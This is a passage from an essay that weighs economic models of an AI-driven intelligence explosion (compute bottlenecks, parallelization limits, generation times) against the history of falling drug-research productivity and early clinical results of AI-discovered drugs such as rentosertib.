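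Davidson also draws on the economist Charles Jones, who suggested in 2003 that substitution is harder in the short run than in the long run. If a factory doubles its staff overnight, the new workers get in each other's way. Over the following years the managers rearrange the factory to use them, and σ rises towards 1. Davidson thinks AI researchers who think quickly could do this rearranging in days or weeks. His best guess for AI research is a σ between about 0.83 and 1, so compute would slow an explosion mainly in its later stages. But at a thousand times today's labor, the two ends of his range give results that differ threefold. He estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (chips times software efficiency) by 100,000 within a year.

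Greenblatt objected in a comment on Davidson's post that such models arbitrarily start from today's mix of labor and compute. He imagines a world with the same chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than normal. Using the same formula, Bob could calculate that billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up progress only about fourfold, yet today's companies already make progress far more than four times faster than Bob would. Greenblatt adds that the compute available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while labor grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become nearly useless along the way.

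This argument works well against the view that raw compute will cap the speedup. It works less well if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, because those models grew along with the supply of chips. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, even as algorithms kept improving.

### Two answers from the same purchases

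Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. In their model, if σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion depends on whether the returns to research, r, are high enough. If σ is below 1, extra labor soon stops helping, and an explosion is possible only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. If they did, human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

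They inferred σ from what companies bought. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher, and the size of the response gives σ:

ln(compute ÷ labor) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook, wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and the price of compute from GPU rental rates. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

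They then changed one assumption, so that researchers need a certain number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. The input became research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is consistent with zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would produce no extra progress.

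A simplified example shows how the same purchases can give opposite answers. Suppose a company's wages and staff stay the same over some years, while computation becomes ten times cheaper and frontier training runs become a hundred times larger. The company spends ten times as much on research compute, which buys a hundred times as much computation. Compute per researcher has risen a hundredfold while the price of compute relative to wages has fallen tenfold, so σ = log 100 ÷ log 10 = 2.

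A frontier-sized experiment, however, now costs ten times as much, because it needs a hundred times the computation at a tenth of the price per unit. The company's larger budget buys the same number of these experiments as before. The number per researcher did not change when their price rose tenfold, so σ = 0.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, and it changed σ enormously. The second depends on the very rough assumption that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on research compute as on training, which is the ratio *The Information*, a news outlet, reported for OpenAI's 2024 spending. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could make the second estimate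 badly wrong.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate, that about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments. A wrong ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

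Even a σ of exactly 1 could prevent an explosion. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill pointed out in 2025 that the returns to research, r, then have to be reduced by compute's share of research spending, which they put at about two thirds. This lowers their central estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, low enough for progress to slow down after automation. Forethought made a smaller correction for a fixed supply of chips, and its range for r extends from below 1 to above 1.

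### Experiments on the research process

Ho and Whitfill concluded that more theory and statistical analysis of existing data would add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and see how much each group improved an algorithm. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, since compute matters less if they do. A third would measure how much software improvement comes from better training data. They admit that testing at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, and few organizations have that much.

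Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both staff and compute across teams, and using AI agents in place of people to save money. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Such a survey would need very precise answers. In the CES function with equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if σ is 2, and few managers could confidently tell the two apart. A tenfold increase would make the difference much clearer, raising output 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if σ is 2. AI companies can now get such an increase by running more agents, whereas it would once have meant hiring thousands of people.

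Without such experiments, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. They measure AI capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making training 2.7 times as efficient raises the score by about 6.5 points. Judging from past data, software appears to have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. So for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff, a 6.5-point gain must multiply research effort by at least 2.7, or increase it by roughly 15 percent per point.

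Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8 in 2026. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even lower. But the gain per point has been increasing, so the result describes the recent past better than the next few years. In a note published by METR (2026), a group that assesses the risks of advanced AI, two researchers write that they have looked at bottlenecks in data, compute and experiments and don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

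### Chips for training

A shortage of chips could also limit progress by constraining the training of the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. Many of the best ideas apparently help only in large training runs.

They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 200, or to a million, adds nothing more until the company has more chips. At that point, even a million excellent AI researchers could not increase capability by improving algorithms alone.

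Another possible cause of the pattern is that researchers knew next year's training runs would be larger, so they looked for algorithms that would suit them. With a fixed number of chips, they might find other algorithms that work well at that scale, but we can't tell from past data how many of those exist.

The supply of chips can also grow. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues model this as a separate feedback loop. This loop is slower than improving software because companies have to build factories and data centers. Local opposition also gets in the way, with at least 20 American data center projects canceled in the first three months of 2026.

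### Steps that have to come one after another

Money can relax the compute limit, at least in part, but some delays remain however much a company spends. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, because the factory can do the same thing twice. Doing the same research twice produces nothing new. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

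The usual models, including the equations behind r, let extra researchers speed up progress without limit. Trammell argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again with what they have learned. He therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, which means the tools for dividing and coordinating research. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for coordinating them. If a company has a million AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only 10,000, a second million adds nothing, while better coordination software could double the pace.

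This limit applies to AI research in two ways. Experiments have serial depth: some computations cannot start until others finish, so more chips allow more runs but don't necessarily make each run shorter. Cognitive work also needs coordination, because a million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans and learn from each other's results. Trammell expects them to coordinate much better than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and logs. He sees this as a large one-time gain, after which progress depends on how fast coordination tools improve.

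In his analysis, whether there is an explosion depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual argument holds and r still determines the outcome. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the software improves, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

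Running experiments in parallel can sometimes save time. Suppose a discovery takes ten experiments in a row, each with two possible results, and each result determines the next experiment. A company with plenty of chips could run every possible follow-up at once and finish in the time of one experiment. It would need 1,023 experiments instead of ten, and over a million if the chain were twenty steps long. Good judgement about which branches to skip would reduce that number, so smarter AI researchers would help more here than additional ones.

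Trammell's account doesn't depend on a particular kind of research, and it fits clinical trials well, though applying it to them is an inference. Companies can run many trials side by side and shorten some of them by enrolling more people. If a trial has to record 300 heart attacks and 2 percent of patients have one each year, it will take a year and a half with 10,000 patients and nine months with 20,000. But a trial that tests whether a drug slows dementia over eighteen months takes at least eighteen months with any number of patients.

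Engineers have several ways to shorten a long training run, while doctors running a dementia trial have almost none. A company can put more chips on a run, wait for faster ones or train a smaller model. Chan and colleagues also suggest improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, which avoids starting again, but they say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

Trammell proposes that researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measure their progress over a fixed period. This would show the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

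### How fast progress could get

Waiting time also changes the mathematics of an explosion. The equations behind r treat progress as continuous, which is why r = 2 leads to infinite progress by about day 102. Toby Ord of Oxford University models progress in discrete steps instead. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the generation time as the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop, from one AI system to the better one it helps build.

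If every trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips can fit into any finite period. Each trip adds a finite improvement, so capability stays finite, however quickly the improvements grow. Ord proves that progress can become infinite by a certain date only if the trips shorten so fast that their total time is finite, and capability keeps growing without bound. For example, if the first trip takes two years and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips fit into four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per trip could really shrink towards zero like this.

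Suppose each trip doubles the quality of the software. The first trip takes six months, which is Forethought's estimate of today's pace, and each later trip takes 30 percent less time than the one before, until the time reaches a minimum.

| Shortest possible trip | Improvement after 20 months | Lasting pace compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | |
| One week | 4,096-fold | 26 times faster |
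| One month | 256-fold | 6 times faster |
| Three months | 32-fold | Twice as fast |

If each pass through the research loop took at least three months, the length of a long training run, progress would only double its current pace instead of becoming a software explosion. The table assumes that each pass brings the same proportional gain. If the gains grew with each pass, progress could keep accelerating. Ord thinks the normal result of a minimum loop length is growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

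Loops differ greatly in length. According to Ord, designing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades, improving a model's main training takes months, and rewriting the software tools around a model can take seconds. He expects the shortest loops to run out of gains quickly because they improve only a small part of the system. A company that waited for a Phase III result before designing its next drug would take roughly ten years to complete each loop, about forty times as long as a three-month training run.

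Ord thinks a takeoff might go through several phases. Progress first grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the work, the research loop gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the loop is as short as it can get, progress becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, until the software approaches some limit on how good it can be. The middle phases could cover a great deal of progress, and an observer in the climbing phase would have trouble knowing when it would end. Ord shows that no one can tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth will explode, because that depends on what happens later.

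Ord doesn't find a ceiling on speed very reassuring. If automation made AI progress ten times faster and progress never sped up again, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. He also suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, because those times strongly affect how an explosion would unfold.

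## Whether weak tests were the main cause of the fall

The drug industry's record matters to AI research only if the causes of the fall also apply there. If strict regulation caused most of the fall, a company that can run experiments without permission has little reason to expect a similar one, but the risk to AI research is much more direct if the main cause was weak tests. Jack Scannell now attributes most of the fall to weak tests, but the 2012 paper in which he and his colleagues named Eroom's law gave four other causes.

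### The four causes of 2012

The best known is the "better than the Beatles" problem. If every new song had to be better than the Beatles' songs, and their records were free and people never tired of them, hardly anyone would earn a living from songwriting. Drug companies are in a similar position, because old medicines keep working and become very cheap.

Effective older drugs also make trials of new ones larger, even when laboratory tests have not got worse. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment and a new drug raises that to 80 percent. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real benefit), a trial needs about 36 patients in each group. If a later drug raises recovery from 80 to 85 percent, its trial needs about 900 in each group, or 25 times as many.

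Regulators also became more cautious. Companies withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib and the cholesterol drug cerivastatin because of dangerous side effects, and according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, health authorities then set stricter standards for new treatments. In 2008 the FDA began to require long-term heart safety trials for every new diabetes drug. The 2012 paper compares this to a ratchet because regulators tighten the rules after each disaster and rarely loosen them.

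Another cause was the habit of adding money and staff. A company racing to launch the first drug of its kind may gain a lot from doubling its team, even if patients get the drug only slightly sooner. Companies could afford this for decades. According to Scannell's OECD essay, the industry's net income was roughly twice its R&D spending in the early 1960s, but R&D spending now exceeds net income.

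The last of the four was overconfidence in basic biology and brute-force screening. Managers believed that knowing more about molecules and testing more of them would make a drug more likely to work in patients. Some therefore replaced older methods, such as testing compounds in infected animals, with faster but less predictive ones.

The paper did not work out how much of the fall each cause explained. It suggested that companies appoint someone to find out why their drugs had failed, a post that Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* calls a "Dead Drugs Officer".

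### Harder ideas

Economists have a more general explanation, that ideas get harder to find in almost any field. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less.

Their best example is computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by about 7 percent a year. For drugs, Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) quotes their finding that research effort rose ninefold while productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007. Productivity then partly recovered, and by 2014 the overall fall was a factor of five.

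These falls are much smaller than the hundredfold fall in Eroom's law, mostly because Bloom and colleagues' drug series starts in 1970. At the Eroom's law rate of halving every nine years, the fall from 1970 to 2007 would be about 17-fold. Bloom and colleagues also adjust spending for researchers' wages, which have risen faster than other prices, so their measure of research effort grows more slowly.

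The chip figures are evidence against blaming weak tests for the fall. Chip engineers have excellent tests, because they can make a chip and measure whether it works, yet their research productivity fell at almost exactly the rate of Eroom's law. Bloom and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but their figures imply that research productivity in a field with good tests can fall as steeply as it did in the drug industry. Chips may be an unusual case because their makers are running into physical limits, a possibility Conversable Economist includes in a list of caveats. But What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the evidence and finds that improvements in many fields take more and more research.

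Scannell and Bosley dislike the explanation that drug discovery has run out of ideas. They call it circular and object that its supporters seldom specify which ideas have run out and underrate how hard the old discoveries were. The OECD essay adds that the number of possible compounds is practically infinite and that plenty of targets remain unused.

They also distinguish between a drug that is hard to find and one that would add little value. A good ulcer drug lowers the value of the next ulcer drug without making it harder to discover. Bloom and colleagues' figures for drugs cannot show which happened, because approvals per researcher would fall in both cases.

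### Cures that put good tests out of use

Scannell's later account starts with the tests. "The best models yield cures so we stop using them," he told Outsourcing-Pharma in *Researchers doing wrong things more efficiently* (2016). "Models" here means the laboratory or animal versions of a disease on which researchers test drugs.

A good disease model leads to a good drug, whose patent eventually expires. Other companies then sell generic copies, often at about a tenth of the original price. Since the 1980s, health systems have increasingly tried generics before newer drugs, and the share of US prescriptions filled with generics rose from about a third in 1994 to over 90 percent now. Companies therefore have little reason to work on that disease again, however good the model is, and research moves to diseases with worse models. In the OECD essay, competition from old drugs and the loss of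 good tests are parts of one process.

Antibiotics are the clearest example. Researchers can infect a mouse with bacteria that also infect people and see whether a compound clears the infection. Companies discovered and launched nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970. Animal models of high blood pressure were also good, and they led to effective drugs that are now cheap generics.

In Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, researchers can easily think of possible treatments but struggle to test them. Ordinary mice do not get the disease, and results in the altered mice used instead are a poor guide to what will help patients. Only human trials can identify the few good treatments, and those trials seldom succeed.

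Researchers can keep using bad disease models for decades, partly out of habit and partly because those models never lead to a cure that would end the need for them.

Companies have little incentive to build better models for testing drugs. Once a drug succeeds in early trials, competitors learn that its mechanism works and can pursue it without paying for the model that revealed it. A new molecule, by contrast, gets a strong patent. As of 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on models that, according to the OECD essay, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

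Hepatitis C provides some of the best evidence for Scannell's account. Scannell and colleagues report that research on drugs that attack the virus directly was impractical until scientists developed "replicons", pieces of viral RNA that copy themselves reliably inside cells in a dish. Chemists could then screen and improve compounds. Because the drugs followed the new test, this case is more convincing than a correlation across diseases.

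Differences between diseases also fit this explanation. Scannell and colleagues cite an analysis of 15,000 pairings of drug mechanism and disease, which found very high success rates for one class of stomach acid drugs and very low ones for cancer. According to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, a cancer drug in Phase II had about a 10 percent chance of approval, while drugs for infections or hormonal diseases had nearly twice that. *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?* (Riccaboni, 2012) also considers the changing mix of research projects in explaining the downturn. But moving every project from infections to cancer would only about double the number of failures per success, and the fall was a hundredfold.

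Failures in human trials cannot account for most of the fall. About one drug in eight now gets through trials, so even if every drug had succeeded in 1950, failures could have raised the cost of an approval at most eightfold. The rest of the hundredfold fall, a factor of about 12 (100 ÷ 8 = 12.5), would have to come from higher spending on each drug tested. If the success rate stayed roughly constant for fifty years, as Scannell's 2012 paper held, failures would explain almost none of the fall.

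Weak tests can also raise spending per drug, because they let through drugs with small benefits, and a trial needs many patients to detect a small benefit. But better old drugs and stricter regulators also lead to larger trials. Scannell told Outsourcing-Pharma that he saw no explanation other than weak tests for why output per dollar declined while research tools became so much more efficient. Another explanation is that the tools sped up the cheaper steps while trials became far more expensive.

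### The decades before 1970

Any explanation of the fall also has to account for the productive decades between about 1940 and 1970. Laboratory work was slow then, little was known about how drugs worked, and trials were often badly designed by modern standards. But researchers gave new compounds to patients early and used the results to adjust the next compounds.

*The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, Drug Target Review, 2025) describes the predictive validity of this method as essentially perfect. As Scannell puts it, "People are a pretty good model of people." Doctors who watch their patients closely still discover new uses for existing medicines. Scannell and Bosley consider this a major source of innovation, even though doctors have only about 1,000 approved drugs to observe.

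The OECD essay notes that many patients in the 1950s and 1960s served as "experimental material", which would horrify people today. Teslo, in *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, argues for a modern version of that era's clinical research, with more human trials and better data from each, so that researchers can use what they learn from patients to improve the next drug.

Early human testing can explain why approvals per dollar were so high in 1950, but it does much less to explain the later fall. At one halving every nine years, approvals per dollar dropped nearly fivefold between 1950 and 1970 (2^(20/9) ≈ 4.7), while early human testing was still in use. Generics cannot have caused that drop either, because health systems did not favor them strongly until the 1980s. Scannell could reply that testing in people became harder during the 1960s, especially after the 1962 law on proof of efficacy, but then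 regulation would be part of the cause.

High profits are a better explanation for these early years. Companies with plenty of money hired more researchers, while the number of approvals stayed about the same. But overspending alone does not explain why the fall continued at a similar rate for another forty years, or why no competitor that spent less took over the industry.

### The rise after 2010

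The recovery after 2010 is evidence that weak tests were a cause of the fall, though weaker evidence than it first appears. Scannell and Bosley attribute the rise in approvals to better models for particular types of cancer and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

Faults in a single gene cause cystic fibrosis, so a laboratory can take airway cells from patients and measure whether a drug corrects the fault. A genetic test then identifies the patients the drug should help. The second part of Scannell and Singh's article in Drug Target Review gives Vertex, which makes the main cystic fibrosis drugs, and Regeneron as examples of companies that choose diseases with unusually strong human genetic evidence. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which many genes and habits each have a small effect.

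Scannell and colleagues also credit managers who put more effort into "truth-oriented" work, which means finding out whether a drug works rather than moving it to the next stage.

The other explanations also fit the rise. Few rare diseases already had good drugs, so a new drug usually did not have to outperform one. Regulators accept smaller trials where patients are scarce. Cheap DNA sequencing also gave researchers new ideas to pursue, and an economist could say that ideas became easier to find for a while. The improvement came from several changes at once, and nobody has separated their effects.

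Ringel, Dethier and colleagues, in *What does it take to make progress in a disease?*, compared diseases that have a successful therapy with diseases that do not. They found that a field typically has to clear five hurdles:

- understanding what drives the disease
- being able to change that biology
- having models that carry over to patients
- identifying the right patients
- measuring whether they improve

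Good models are only one of the five. A supporter of Scannell could reply that a valid test also includes understanding the disease and measuring patients' response. Weak tests matter a great deal under that broad definition, but it also covers much of what others call hard biology.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Good, cheap old drugs | Costs rise most where old drugs work well | Repeated failure in Alzheimer's disease, where there was little to beat |
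| Cautious regulators | Productivity drops when rules tighten | A fall that began before the 1962 law |
| More money and staff | Spending follows profits while approvals stay level | The doubling of approvals after 2010 |
| Faith in brute force | The fall begins with large-scale screening | The first thirty years of the fall |
| Harder ideas | A steady decline in many fields | Why the decline stopped around 2010 |
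| Loss of good tests | Success wherever a good test exists | The fall between 1950 and 1970 |

Weak tests probably best explain which diseases got new drugs and why much faster screening helped so little. The evidence does not show that they caused most of the hundredfold fall. Rising costs per trial must have contributed a great deal, and those costs have several causes.

### Counterparts in AI research

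Each of these causes has some counterpart in AI research, but some counterparts are much stronger than others. The comparisons are inferences, since Scannell, Bloom and their co-authors were not writing about automated AI research.

Older AI models resemble generic drugs in some ways. They are cheap and good enough for many customers, so a company may earn less from a new model than it hoped. But a new drug has to displace an old one, whereas gains in AI research build on each other. Small improvements are also much cheaper to detect in AI. By the same formula as in the drug trial, a company needs about 900 test questions per model to detect a rise in accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, and about 25,000 to detect a rise from 80 to 81 percent. Either test costs very little compared with enrolling patients. Cheap older models are therefore a weak obstacle for a company that wants better AI researchers,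 and they hinder it mainly by reducing its revenue.

Government testing of AI models before release is also a weak counterpart to drug regulation. A company needs the FDA's permission before it gives a new drug to anyone, so the agency controls human trials as well as sales. Testing an AI model before release can delay sales, but the developer can meanwhile use the model in its own research. The resemblance would be much closer if governments restricted large training runs or the use of new models inside companies. The history of drug regulation suggests that such rules might follow a serious accident and then stay in place.

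Inflated budgets have a closer parallel in AI research. AI companies race to release the best model and often duplicate one another's work, just as drug companies did. But drug companies spent more and got about the same number of drugs, whereas a bigger training run usually produces a better model even without new ideas. AI research could therefore become less productive per dollar while AI systems kept improving quickly. Automation may make overspending worse, since adding a thousand agents takes much less thought than hiring a thousand scientists.

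Overconfidence in brute force could easily recur in AI research. An AI company can count the experiments its agents run and the code they write long before it knows whether that work has improved its models, whereas Scannell and Bosley call a test's predictive validity "an educated guess at best".

Ideas are almost certainly getting harder to find in AI research too, but that need not stop it from accelerating. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* represents this problem with a number, φ, that sets whether progress makes further advances easier or harder. A separate number, θ, sets how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest, so a field can have one problem without the other. The software returns r in the intelligence-explosion argument already allow for ideas getting harder to find. A field can have a high r even while productivity per researcher falls, as chip research did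 by Davidson's estimate.

The loss of good tests has the most uneven parallel in AI research. As AI systems master the tasks that a computer can check, more of the remaining goals will be hard to measure, such as choosing a worthwhile research question or behaving well when nobody is checking. Like treatments for Alzheimer's disease, methods for reaching these goals are easy to propose but hard to evaluate.

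But an AI company can keep improving a skill its systems are already good at. A cured disease offers a drug company little further business, while better coding helps an AI company with its later work. Reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance also stays useful and fairly easy to measure. The supply of good tests may last a long time if the aim is only to make AI research more efficient, but it will probably run short sooner if the aim is an AI system that is good at everything.

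AI companies also have better reasons than drug companies to invest in tests. A successful drug trial shows competitors which mechanism works, but an AI company can keep a good internal test secret and use it on every later model. It can also try a change on some of its users within days, much as doctors before 1970 tried new compounds on their patients. Most such trials now put users at little risk, but if a bad release becomes capable of serious harm, AI companies may lose that freedom for the same reasons drug researchers did.

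## What AI-designed drugs have shown so far

In the 1990s, drug companies used robots to make and test compounds in bulk. Now they use AI systems to propose which compounds to make, and sometimes which target to aim at. The results so far are evidence on Scannell's argument that weak tests held back the first round of automation. If he is right, AI should mainly improve the early stages, where laboratory tests already predict fairly well what will happen in people. If slow search was the limit, drugs found with AI should succeed more often in every phase of human trials.

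Results from the first two phases of human trials can distinguish the two accounts fairly well. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests the theory that acting on the target helps patients. Companies have good laboratory tests for a molecule's properties but not for theories of disease, so Scannell's account predicts a higher success rate in Phase I and little change in Phase II.

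### Success rates

The most widely cited figures come from Jayatunga and colleagues, who in 2024 published the first industry-wide analysis of AI-discovered drugs. Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024) attributes the analysis to BCG, a consulting firm that advises drug companies. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of over 100 "AI-native" biotechnology companies, those built around AI from the start, and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Only 24 had a Phase I result and 10 a Phase II result.

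| | Phase I success | Phase II success |
|---|---|---|
| AI-native companies (BCG, 2024) | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| AI-enabled programs at small companies (IQVIA, 2026) | 75% | About the same as similar companies |
| All drugs (Sertkaya and Berger) | 60% | 36% |

Scannell's account predicts this pattern, but the samples are tiny. The 95 percent confidence interval for 21 successes out of 24 in Phase I runs from 68 to 97 percent, so the Phase I advantage is probably more than luck. For 4 out of 10 in Phase II, the interval runs from 12 to 74 percent. Even if AI had raised the Phase II success rate from 36 to 60 percent, ten drugs would produce four or fewer successes about one time in six.

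The choice of comparison matters too. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook compared the same 40 percent with an industry average of 29 percent and counted it as an improvement.

Jayatunga and colleagues also defined "AI-discovered" broadly, to include small molecules, biologics and vaccines that AI helped to find, drugs aimed at targets that AI picked, and old drugs for which AI suggested a new use. A repurposed drug has often been through safety trials already, so it should pass Phase I easily, whatever AI contributed.

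Andreas Bender, who studies computational drug discovery, and his colleagues offer another reason to doubt the Phase I advantage. As *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarizes their argument, most AI programs work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If so, the companies chose easier problems, and the Phase II figure would be slightly disappointing, because drugs based on well-understood biology ought to do better than average there too.

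Newer counts have added little. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, describes an abstract by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*. By its account, the abstract counted 117 AI-enabled drugs at 63 companies, of which 60 had completed Phase I and 8 had completed Phase II. Eight is fewer than the ten in the 2024 analysis, so the two teams must have used different definitions. Completing a trial also doesn't necessarily mean the drug succeeded in it.

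*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) has the best recent data on success rates. IQVIA compared programs it had verified as using AI with other programs at companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI-enabled programs passed Phase I, a substantially higher share than in the comparison group. Phase II success rates were about equal, and too few drugs had completed Phase III to analyze. Roland warns that the AI-enabled group is small and that success rates for the industry as a whole did not change.

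Roland makes a good point in AI's favor. The Phase II success rate didn't drop, as it would have if AI had only hurried weak drugs through Phase I, so a larger share of the drugs that enter trials now survive both phases.

At Sertkaya and Berger's success rates, raising the Phase I rate from 60 to 75 percent would raise approvals per 100 drugs entering Phase I from about 12.5 to 15.6, if nothing else changed. That 25 percent gain would offset about three years of Eroom's law, though the gain per dollar would be smaller. A company would need a fifth fewer laboratory programs and Phase I trials for each approval, but would still have to put nearly five drugs through Phase II and between one and two through Phase III.

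### Rentosertib

Rentosertib comes closest to a fair test of AI in drug discovery, because AI was used both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine's software ranked possible targets using data from scarred tissue, the scientific literature and patents. The top-ranked target was a protein called TNIK, which few companies had considered for this disease. A second program then designed molecules to block TNIK.

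*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from discovering the target to choosing a candidate. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that its programs now take 12 to 18 months on average, compared with two and a half to four years for conventional methods, and that chemists make only 60 to 200 molecules in each. By contrast, screening campaigns in the 1990s tested half a million compounds at a time.

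After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a Phase IIa trial in 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Patients took a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which falls as the lungs scar. Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day.

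Reports of the placebo result differ, but the trial's *Nature Medicine* paper reports a fall of 20.3 mL. AJMC, a managed care journal, gives the paper's confidence interval as a fall of 116.1 mL to a rise of 75.6 mL. The interval is wide because each group had only about 18 patients. If patients on the drug varied as much as those on placebo, a trial would need about 40 patients per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Quality-of-life results were mostly inconclusive, though patients on the highest dose reported less trouble with coughing.

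The Phase IIa trial is encouraging but weak evidence that the drug works. Insilico nevertheless skipped Phase IIb, the larger trial that usually comes next, and went straight to Phase III in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. The new trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, making it about four times as large and as long as the Phase IIa trial. The company announced the new trial in July 2026, and the first patient took a dose on 9 September, according to IntuitionLabs.

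Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls the trial's design "surprisingly traditional". Insilico expects to enroll the last patient in November 2028, see initial results in December 2029 and, if all goes well, win approval in September 2030. Enrollment would take 26 months, more than twice as long as each patient's treatment. Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the work until there is a drug candidate, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

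Those dates give an estimate of the time AI saved overall. Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the whole project would take about 129 months. With a conventional first stage of two and a half to four years, the project would have taken 141 to 159 months. AI made the early work roughly two to three times faster but the whole project only 1.1 to 1.2 times faster, much as Amdahl's law would suggest.

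Other drugs with targets or uses chosen by AI have already disappointed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, did not get beyond an early trial. Recursion's drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels proved safe in a mid-stage (Phase II) trial, but there was little evidence that it worked (Fortune, 2025). A good molecule aimed at the wrong mechanism typically produces this result, but so can a badly designed trial or too low a dose. About two in three drugs fail in Phase II anyway, so a few failures prove little.

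### Zasocitinib

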